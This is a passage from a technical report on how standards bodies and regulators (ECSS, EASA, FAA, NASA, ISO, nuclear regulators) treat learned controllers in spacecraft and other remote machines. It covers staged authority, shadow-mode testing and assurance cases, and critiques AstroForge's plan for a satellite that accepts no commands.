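Another weakness of the handbook's example is that if the expected range is wrong, the software will reject correct measurements, as Hakuto-R's did. A project that copied the design would have to show that the range was right, preferably with a sensor that neither the network nor the range depended on.

### Failure analysis before the safety cage

ECSS recommends at least a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects on the whole system. For a network, it suggests checking whether the function could fail to run, run incorrectly or run at the wrong time. It also suggests checking for too many or too few inputs or outputs, and for values that are wrong, outside the permitted range or of the wrong data type.

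DART's false position would be classed as a "wrong value", and the delay in InnoCube's wheels is a reason to ask about timing. The method is useful because engineers can apply it without understanding how the network works internally. But it doesn't show which inputs make the network behave incorrectly, or how often this happens, so a team still needs to test it.

The failures that the analysis finds determine what the safety cage has to prevent. In the handbook's example, a network decides when a Moon lander should fire its engine. Firing too late would cause a crash, while firing too early would waste fuel, which ECSS considers less serious if enough remains. Hakuto-R showed that a team shouldn't assume enough will remain. ECSS suggests comparing the network's output with a conventional estimate and trusting the conventional estimate more as the lander descends. It tells designers to consider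 the time available for a response, but gives no method for calculating how late a backup could take over and still land the craft.

For category B software, ECSS advises running the network and the cage on hardware that shares as few resources as possible, including power, memory and data connections. It also advises recording the inputs and outputs of both whenever the cage rejects a command. These records would help a ground team reconstruct a failure, provided the machine transmits them before they are lost.

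### Is the caution about proofs out of date?

The ECSS handbook describes mathematical verification as difficult for all but trivial models, including shallow networks. It recommends using the method with care and confirming the results with sampled tests. It also recommends comparing the method with a safety cage, since neither is necessarily simpler.

The results of the 2026 verification competition suggest that this caution is now too pessimistic for questions about a single output, but it still holds for a machine's motion over time. ECSS expects better methods to eventually let some safety-critical networks operate without a safety cage, but the results so far don't justify removing one.

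### European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed guidance on how to justify trust in a trained network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* compares it with the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approach. Its writers, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, all work for aerospace companies that may need approval from these agencies.

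EASA's central idea is learning assurance, a set of planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process. Ordinary aviation standards require developers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. A network's weights aren't linked to requirements in this way, so EASA asks for evidence about where the data came from, how training proceeded and how well the finished network handles new inputs. A company must also show that moving the network from the training computer to the aircraft hasn't worsened its behaviour. AFRL's processor-in-the-loop tests served a similar purpose.

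According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA applies its guidance to early projects through special conditions agreed for each case. The guidance isn't yet a general route to approval. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07.

Aviation standards grade equipment from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will at first accept machine learning only in equipment graded C or lower, and only if the network was trained by supervised learning before use. Its guidance also focuses on systems that assist people or work alongside them, and EASA has left more independent automation for later. A network that lands a spacecraft by itself after reinforcement learning would fall outside the guidance because of both its training and its independence.

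EASA also differs from ECSS on backups. Under ECSS, adequate protection can lower a network's category, but EASA initially allows no reduction merely because the network is one part of a larger system.

### Starting with a cruise-altitude adviser

The FAA has started with individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe a small neural network from the company that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules, including a description of the training data, the operational design domain and test results.

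This is a useful precedent for documenting a network, but the network's task is easy. The network is graded D, a pilot decides whether to follow its advice, and the conventional algorithm provides a natural check on its answers. A spacecraft controller gives commands without a pilot, and for many tasks nobody knows the single best command.

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Its first approvals will cover only fixed networks, and the European authorities agree on this point.

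### A joint standard that keeps slipping

European and American industry bodies are jointly writing a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. An aviation authority can accept such a standard as a way to meet its rules, but the standard doesn't become law by itself.

The ECSS handbook gave 2023 as the planned publication date for ARP6983 / ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, gave a new target of June 2026. By the time of that presentation, the committee had received about 1,800 comments in its first American ballot, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft due by 31 December 2026.

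The first edition of the SAE International and EUROCAE standard will cover only supervised learning that ends before use, and only up to level C. The two bodies leave reinforcement learning to a second edition. EUROCAE plans to report by 30 June 2027 on what the first edition would lack for reinforcement learning, and the committee will then have to write the missing requirements.

Operators shouldn't copy aviation's grades directly, even after the standard is published, because those grades measure danger to people. The loss of an uncrewed probe may harm nobody, so its controller could receive a low grade even though a failure would end a mission that took ten years to prepare. ECSS's grades fit better because they include loss of the mission.

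### When must a network explain itself?

EASA's guidance contains the clearest requirement for explanation. Any safety-related AI has to be understandable to an appropriate degree, and EASA distinguishes the explanations that engineers and inspectors need from those that pilots and other users need. It also calls for data to be recorded so that investigators can work out how an accident happened.

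A controller under ice or on Mars has no pilot on site, and a message explaining a command may reach the operator long after the machine has carried it out. The most important explanations in these environments are therefore those for engineers before launch and for investigators afterwards.

Companies might meet the requirement with a more readable design, rules extracted from a network, or heatmaps that mark the important parts of an image. EASA expects additional safety measures where full insight is impossible, so opacity alone doesn't rule out a network. But a heatmap could satisfy an inspector without revealing a fault, just as attribution gave the same result for the safe and dangerous versions of the CubeSat's tiny network. Under a stronger requirement, the team would have to use the explanation to make a prediction, then test that prediction.

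ECSS asks for less, advising teams to prefer understandable models where possible and to start with the simplest one that works. It accepts that teams can favour performance in applications that gain nothing from explanation. It also warns that explanation methods give only a partial picture of a network.

### NASA's rules and the problem of code coverage

NASA's software rules, NPR 7150.2D, took effect in March 2022 and bind the agency's projects. A companion standard, NASA-STD-8739.8B, sets out the work of software assurance staff. The rules apply to software in general, and some fit a neural network well. For example, safety-critical software must detect accidental changes to its memory and return to a known safe state. A checksum on the network's weights would help meet that requirement.

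A neural network can satisfy other rules with very little testing. NASA requires tests of safety-critical code to show that every condition in every decision can change that decision's outcome by itself. In ordinary flight software, this forces engineers to test the branch that handles a failed sensor. A neural network may use the same few lines of code for every unit, and the only decision in that code is whether a number is positive. One input to a large network can exercise both outcomes across its units. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that under aviation standards, too, a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

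ECSS mentions a substitute that counts how many of a network's units the tests have switched on. This count can show that a test set is too narrow. But the tests can switch on every unit at some point and still miss a dangerous combination of conditions, such as strong sunlight and a broken panel cable.

NASA's standards are stronger on loss of communication and faults. JPL's rules on safe mode and critical events apply however the controller was made, so a learned controller must either meet them itself or rely on conventional software that does.

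### General guidance on AI and functional safety

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write standards for many industries, published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 in January 2024. The report provides guidance and contains no requirements. The two organizations have been developing a more formal successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

TR 5469 sorts AI into three classes by how well engineers can justify its safety. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. The second class needs methods beyond those standards, which engineers can identify. No known methods are sufficient for the third. A short control formula found by a search might belong in the first class. A small neural network that outputs torque commands might belong in the second if its team can combine proofs, tests and a monitor. A neural network that has to recognise any dangerous terrain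 from camera images may belong in the third.

The report also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function itself from AI that can only affect one indirectly. This distinction supports designs in which conventional software can override the AI. But the report leaves each industry to decide how much evidence is enough, so a lander's engineers won't find the answer in it.

### Ships, submersibles and nuclear sites

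The International Maritime Organization has been preparing a code for autonomous ships. In 2025 it planned to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and bring a mandatory one into force in 2032. The code is for cargo ships, so it wouldn't govern a small research vehicle like *Ran*. Its approach to lost communication would also need changing, because a ship can enter a planned fallback state, such as stopping or anchoring, but this wouldn't save a vehicle under an ice shelf.

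Classification societies inspect ships and set technical rules for them. One of them, Lloyd's Register, published a code in 2017 for uncrewed marine systems, including underwater vehicles, that sets goals and lets designers propose how to meet them. Classification rules bind owners who choose classification or whose insurers or customers require it. Operators still have to decide what a learned controller should do when the vehicle's way out is blocked.

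British nuclear regulation is binding but rarely prescribes a technology. A site operator must meet the conditions of its licence and justify its activities in a safety case, which is similar to an assurance case. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess the case against published principles. For computer-based safety systems, they look for evidence of careful development and for independent checks of the finished product.

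ONR's 2021 report on AI is research to inform regulation and sets no binding requirements. Nor do the high-level principles for AI in nuclear applications that the British, American and Canadian regulators jointly published in September 2024. The lack of binding requirements may matter less for a robot in a glovebox. If the walls contain the material and hardware limits the robot's force, the safety case may not need to rely much on the network, though it would still need to cover a robot that gets stuck and blocks the port.

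### Which omissions are real gaps?

| | Reinforcement learning | Learning after deployment | Explanation | Run-time monitoring | Long silence | No repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSS handbook | Brief description | Advised against for most spacecraft | Preferred where useful | Recommended, with examples | Send selected data | Secure uploads, stored versions |
| EASA guidance | Not yet fully addressed | Not accepted at first | Required for safety-related uses | Recording required; monitors under study | Aircraft return within hours or days | Aircraft can be serviced |
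| ARP6983/ED-324 draft | Left to second edition | Excluded | Human factors excluded | Mostly left to system design | Aircraft return within hours or days | Aircraft can be serviced |
| NASA and JPL rules | No specific method | General rules for software changes | No specific method | Fault detection required | Safe mode lasts between contacts | Fault protection required |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | General principles | General principles | A property to assess | Conventional safeguards discussed | Left to each industry | Left to each industry |
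| British nuclear regulation | Left to the safety case | Left to the safety case | Left to the safety case | Left to the safety case | Left to the safety case | Left to the safety case |

No standard could set one survival time for every machine, because a satellite that passes a ground station several times a day needs a different figure from a vehicle that spends a month under ice. JPL handles this well by tying the time in safe mode to the mission's schedule of contacts, so the project supplies the number and a reviewer can check it. Projects can set bit-flip rates, permitted failure probabilities and operational design domains in the same way.

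Existing standards leave a gap on reinforcement learning that a project can't close by supplying a number. Reviewers need an accepted way to judge whether the simulator is accurate enough and whether the reward describes the task. They also need to know how to choose test cases when the controller's own commands determine the situations it encounters next. ECSS's handbook and the aviation drafts cover labelled data at length, but most of that material doesn't answer these questions.

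A team might try to avoid the gap by training one network through reinforcement learning and a second to copy it. The second network's training might qualify as supervised learning because it uses recorded examples, but the "correct" answers in those examples would be the first network's commands, including any mistakes. A reviewer should therefore ask for the same evidence about the simulator and the reward as if the first network were going to fly.

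The authorities have mostly chosen to exclude learning after deployment. That is reasonable for a satellite that can receive a tested update from the ground. The exclusion leaves a gap only for missions that can't receive updates, such as a long journey under ice, and even there a frozen network with a few adjustable parameters may be enough.

Existing standards partly address the fact that the machine can't be repaired. Conventional rules require spare parts, fault detection and safe modes, but not a test of the learned controller on a damaged machine. ECSS warns about failed engines but doesn't require a test with an engine disabled. A customer can add such a test to the contract now, specifying the faults, the time allowed for recovery and the functions that must survive.

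## When should a learned controller be given authority?

A contract can require tests on a damaged machine, but the operator still has to decide how much the controller may do in service. Operators face what Hobbs and colleagues call the "trust gap", in which a controller needs experience to earn trust but can't gain that experience until operators trust it.

AstroForge, a Californian company that plans to mine asteroids for metals, argues in its *Mission 2 Preview* that tests on Earth can't remove gravity, so a company can learn what goes wrong only by sending spacecraft into deep space, and should do so as quickly and as often as possible. That can work for a company that can afford to lose several spacecraft and finds out why it lost each one, but it is a poor plan for the owner of a single vehicle under ice, who may get back neither the vehicle nor its data.

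Operators can also break the circle by starting with permissions that do little harm if the controller misuses them. Each stage then only has to provide enough evidence to justify the next. Before letting the CubeSat's network work alone for a whole orbit, operators might ask for 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one turn in 20, because a backup would handle the failures. Fifty-nine varied turns without a failure would show that, which takes about a month at two turns a day.

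### Five levels of authority

For the CubeSat, or a similar satellite with thrusters, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the network may do | Evidence for promotion | Reason for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Compute commands that nobody carries out | Commands arrive on time; engineers can explain every large difference from the working controller | A late command, a wrong checksum or an unexplained difference |
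| Advice | Propose waypoints for approval | Approved waypoints produce the predicted motion | Unsafe proposals, or operators who approve without checking |
| Short reversible actions | Turn the satellite for a few minutes, far from the Sun, during a ground pass | 59 varied turns without a failure; working handovers to the backup | A broken limit, or a handover caused by a real fault |
| Longer unsupervised periods | Control pointing for an orbit, then a day, then a week | Steady wheel speeds, power and temperature; correct behaviour during planned silence | A slow drift towards a limit, or a missed report |
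| Irreversible actions | Fire thrusters, or release a part | Rehearsals up to the last reversible moment; ground tests with faults; a fallback that can finish the job | Any serious doubt before that moment |

A network demoted from shadow mode goes back to the engineers. At the higher stages, conventional software on the satellite should be able to demote the network immediately, but only people should promote it. A retrained network should start again in shadow mode. An unchanged network should also start again if a wheel has worn out, because the evidence from earlier turns came from a satellite with healthy wheels.

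An advisory stage works for waypoints and plans, which people have time to read. Nobody can approve a wheel torque every second, so a network that sets torques has to go straight from shadow mode to short periods of control with a live monitor. Advice also depends on operators checking it, and an operator who has approved 200 sensible waypoints may stop looking at them closely. The team can measure this by adding a few bad waypoints to the queue and counting how many the operators catch. In a radioactive cell with a good video link, a controller could stay at the advisory stage permanently.

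Actions that operators on the ground can undo are good ones to let a learned controller take early on. Underwood, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) describe ASTRA, a NASA software payload on a commercial satellite. They intend version 2.0 to manage the host satellite's power, including by switching off non-essential equipment when the satellite generates too little. Operators can usually switch such equipment on again.

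Operators can test a controller for longer periods without intervention while they still have a working radio. They agree not to intervene for a week, but they watch the telemetry and keep the right to end the test. Testing in stages limits what operators risk at each step, but it doesn't make the last step safe. The team behind the underwater vehicle *Ran* also worked up to its difficult dives in stages and still lost the vehicle.

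Authority over irreversible actions is the hardest to justify, because the earlier stages can't include them. A docking satellite can approach to five metres, stop and retreat as many times as its fuel allows, but a lander can't practise its last hundred metres on the planet. Its operator could let conventional software land it, run the network in shadow mode during the descent, and use the recording to prepare for the next mission.

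### What shadow mode can't show

In shadow mode, the network runs on the flight computer and receives real sensor readings. Engineers learn whether its commands arrive on time, whether flight inputs resemble the training data, and how often its monitors would raise false alarms. But the vehicle carries out only the working controller's commands, so the recording contains only their results.

Suppose the CubeSat's conventional controller halves the pointing error every second, while the network has a flaw that makes the error grow by 5% every second. During the shadow test, the conventional controller holds the satellite within 0.1 degrees of its target. From an error of 0.1 degrees, its command would reduce the error to 0.05 degrees after one second, and the network's would increase it to 0.105. These results differ by less than 0.06 degrees, which sensor noise could easily hide, and a month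 of shadow testing could produce only differences this small. If the network were in control, the error would reach 1.9 degrees after a minute and 35 degrees after two, beyond the 30 degrees that the mission allows.

Engineers can start a simulator from recorded flight states and let the network steer from there. This test finds the flaw in the example, because the simulated error grows, but it can't find a flaw that depends on something the simulator leaves out, such as a wheel that responds late. Engineers can observe the real effects of the network's commands only after the satellite carries some of them out, so the first real turns should be short and far from the Sun.

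The gap is wider for decisions about faults. If a network in shadow mode recommends restarting a radio, the operators can find out whether that would work only by following the recommendation, and then they have moved to the advice stage.

### Joining the evidence with AMLAS

By the time operators consider giving a controller more authority, they may have simulations, proofs, hardware tests and flight recordings, each covering different conditions. An assurance case is the argument that connects this evidence to the decision. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) present AMLAS, a six-stage method for building an assurance case alongside the network's development, in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. They often draw the argument as a diagram in which a main claim divides into narrower ones until each is supported by evidence. The diagram also records the context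 and assumptions on which the argument depends.

In one worked example, a car uses a network to recognise road signs. The network may read a sign correctly but misjudge its location. If the sign applies only to cars leaving a motorway, the car could stop abruptly on the main carriageway. Measuring how many signs the network reads correctly wouldn't reveal this danger.

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. A satellite that finds wildfires in its images and alerts firefighters is a natural case. The CubeSat's network, trained by trial and error, needs some adaptation:

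| AMLAS stage | Satellite fire detector | CubeSat's pointing network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Who relies on the alerts, and what happens if the satellite misses a fire | How bad pointing could damage the sensor, and what else protects it |
| 2. Requirements | For example, find 95% of fires above a stated size in every type of terrain | Propose no waypoint within 45 degrees of the Sun |
| 3. Data | Labelled images with smoke, thin cloud and sunlit water | A simulator checked against measurements, and a reward that matches the task |
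| 4. Learning | Reasons for the choice of network and training method | The same, with results from several training runs |
| 5. Verification | Images kept apart from training | New simulated conditions, searches for failures and proofs about single commands |
| 6. Deployment | Tests with the real camera and processor, and a plan for cloudy days | Hardware tests, the live monitor and handovers to the backup |

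Engineers go back to earlier stages when the evidence requires it. If verification shows that the fire detector misses fires under thin cloud, they can write a requirement for that condition, collect more images of it and retrain the detector. They may also find that firefighters have other ways to learn about a fire, which changes the scope and could justify a less demanding requirement.

Promoting a controller also changes the context for its assurance case. A case for five-minute turns during a ground pass may assume that an operator is watching. That assumption is false during an unsupervised week, so the team has to revise the case before the promotion, even if the network is unchanged. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument from another safety case can be dangerous if it doesn't suit the new one. A team would make this mistake if it copied its short-turn argument and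 changed only the duration. To reduce the danger, Paterson and colleagues provide explicit patterns that keep the structure of a good argument and leave blanks for each team to fill with details of its own system.

### One claim, and what would defeat it

For the CubeSat at the third stage, the main claim is that its sensor will stay at least 45 degrees from the Sun during short turns. One narrower claim is that the monitor will stop the turn in time if the network turns the sensor towards the Sun. The context is a satellite with healthy wheels that turns at no more than one degree per second.

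At one degree per second, the wheels need 10 degrees to stop the turn. The monitor checks once a second, so the sensor may travel another degree before the monitor reacts, and the monitor's own Sun sensor may be wrong by 1 degree. These add up to 12 degrees, so if the monitor orders a stop 57 degrees from the Sun, the sensor should halt no closer than 45 degrees.

A calibration of the Sun sensor, timing measurements from the flight processor, and a braking test would support the sum. The team could also simulate 299 turns, adding a dangerous error to the network's waypoints in each. If the monitor stops them all in time, the team can be 95% confident that the monitor would stop at least 99% of such turns in time.

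Suppose a recording from orbit shows that one wheel did not respond to a braking command for five seconds as it passed through zero speed. InnoCube's wheels sometimes failed to respond for several seconds in the same way. During such a delay, the sensor would travel 5 more degrees and could come within 40 degrees of the Sun. The claim is therefore false, even though the recorded turn may have been harmless because the Sun was far away. The 299 simulated turns are not evidence against this, because the simulated wheels always responded at once.

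Operators should then reduce the network's authority at least until they repair the argument. They could move the monitor's threshold to 62 degrees if five seconds is the longest delay they need to cover, or keep the wheels away from zero speed. Either change would need its own evidence. The team should also write down before the flight which observations would defeat each claim, because somebody under pressure may otherwise dismiss the late wheel as an oddity.

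### AstroForge's plan to stop sending commands

AstroForge has announced a staged plan for its software, Solo, which will first fly in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, a mission to a near-Earth asteroid, and then run a satellite called Autonomy-1 in Earth orbit. The company's chief executive, Matt Gialich, wrote in a post on 22 September 2026 that "we do not intend to send the spacecraft a single command" after it separates from its rocket (quoted in Wall, 2026, *'Without a single command from the ground'*). Autonomy-1 will send telemetry and scientific data to the ground but receive no information in return.

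Wall calls Solo an "intelligence model", and Gialich writes that it works on top of AstroForge's conventional flight software. Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* reports that Solo monitors nearly 2,500 sensors for anomalies and decides what to do next. Neither article explains how the company trained Solo, so it isn't clear how much of it is a learned controller in this report's sense.

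Launch delays have already weakened the plan's first step. AstroForge finished assembling DeepSpace-2 in June 2026 and expected to launch it late that year (isstracker.pl, *AstroForge completes DeepSpace-2 spacecraft*). It shares a rocket with the lunar lander IM-3. *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) reports that IM-3 has slipped into 2027, and the lander's maker now aims for March or April (Zacks Equity Research, 2026, *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook*).

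Autonomy-1 will fly on the first launch of Stoke Space's Nova rocket. In September, Dinner (2026), in *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets*, gave early 2027 as the target. By late November, *Stoke Space завершила разработку двигателя для новой многоразовой ракеты Nova* (2026) gave the date only as 2027 and described the upper stage as still in testing. Autonomy-1 could therefore launch before Solo has run in shadow mode in deep space, which would mean AstroForge had skipped a stage of its plan.

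### Is it worth giving up the means of rescue?

The company has good reasons to want fewer people controlling its spacecraft. Clubic quotes it as citing limited communications, expensive ground stations and specialist teams, and says that about a hundred operators worked in eight-hour shifts on NASA's asteroid mission OSIRIS-REx. AstroForge's *Ground Communications* adds that few commercial dishes are at least 50 feet across, and that many belong to national agencies. A company with dozens of probes couldn't afford to run each one that way. A spacecraft that accepts no commands also can't be harmed by an operator's mistaken command.

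These are mostly reasons to need few commands in deep space, and they don't require a satellite in Earth orbit to be unreachable. Autonomy-1 can use smaller dishes, and AstroForge needs ground stations anyway to collect its telemetry. A satellite with an unused command receiver would test Solo just as well, as long as the company published every command it sent. AstroForge's quoted statements could describe either an unused receiver or no receiver, which are very different designs. The international Radio Regulations also require satellites to be able to stop transmitting on command, which would be hard without a receiver.

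Gialich's *Flight Software at AstroForge* describes two radiation-hardened microcontrollers on the company's DeepSpace-2 that manage power, heat and the radios. They can restart the main computers and turn off the propulsion system in an emergency. If the spacecraft uses more power than it generates, the software tries to keep the computers and radios on so that operators can diagnose the problem and send a command to fix it. The microcontrollers could contain many of Solo's mistakes if Autonomy-1 has them too. But Autonomy-1 will never receive instructions, so it needs a tested way to leave every protective mode by itself.

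DART is a warning because it also had no means of receiving commands, so operators could not intervene. When the Remote Agent failed, operators could step in and later run it again. AstroForge's own record is another reason for caution. It took 20 days to get a signal from its first satellite, Brokkr-1, and the solar panels deployed more than four months after launch, according to Payload's *AstroForge provides an update on its Brokkr-1 demo mission*. The company then lost its second spacecraft, Odin, after communication problems in 2025. Spacecraft with such poor links do need better autonomy, but neither mission shows that Solo would have recovered them.

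A satellite without a receiver also can't accept information, so nobody could warn it that another satellite was approaching or correct its clock. Nor could anyone give Solo control in stages after reading the telemetry. Conventional software could give Solo control on a timer, but it would do so whether or not the shadow-mode results were good.

A better design would keep a receiver that accepts a few authenticated commands, such as disabling Solo, entering safe mode and switching off the transmitter. AstroForge could still attempt its record and would lose only the claim that rescue was impossible. Before launch, AstroForge should state which of Solo's decisions will count as evidence, because a satellite that points its panels at the Sun and encounters no faults might survive for months without Solo doing anything the conventional software couldn't.

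### Who accepts the remaining risk?

Some risk remains after every stage, and somebody has to accept it. That person should have the authority to refuse and shouldn't be the engineer who built the network or the manager whose launch date depends on it. The record of the decision should list the permitted actions, the evidence, the known weaknesses and the date the permission ends.

An owner can reasonably accept a high chance of losing its own machine. AstroForge knew before Brokkr-1's launch that its refinery's magnetic field could disturb the satellite, and Payload reports that the company launched anyway to avoid a long delay and the loss of its launch payment. If a satellite costs $5 million and giving a learned controller authority over it adds a 10% chance of loss, the added expected loss is $500,000. The owner may well save more than that on staff. Investors and customers can make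 the same judgement if the owner tells them the odds honestly. NASA must also make this judgement for Autonomy-1, because the satellite will carry COMPASS, a NASA instrument.

Acceptable risk can fall even when nobody's safety is at stake. NASA called its early commercial lunar landers "shots on goal" and accepted that some would fail. Only one of the four flown so far fully succeeded, Foust reports, and NASA now wants better odds because it is counting on later landers to support a Moon base. A controller good enough for an early lander may be too unreliable for one carrying supplies that people are waiting for.

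The sum in dollars leaves out people who never agreed to the risk. Debris from a collision can threaten operators who gained nothing from the experiment, however cheap the satellite was. The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities, so a company can't accept this risk alone. Its regulator should ask what the satellite could do at worst with Solo in control. If the satellite has no thrusters and will soon burn up in the atmosphere, it may be able to do very little harm, and the regulator can allow a bold experiment. If it can change its orbit, the case for a working receiver is much stronger.

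The same distinction applies elsewhere. The owner of a cheap underwater vehicle may accept its loss in open water, but a vehicle lost under an Antarctic ice shelf would also leave its batteries in a protected environment. A nuclear operator may accept a broken robot arm, but not an arm that can tear the glovebox and expose the workers outside. If a lander is bound for a place that might harbour life, its controller's permitted failure rate must take into account contamination after a crash, even if losing the lander would be acceptable.
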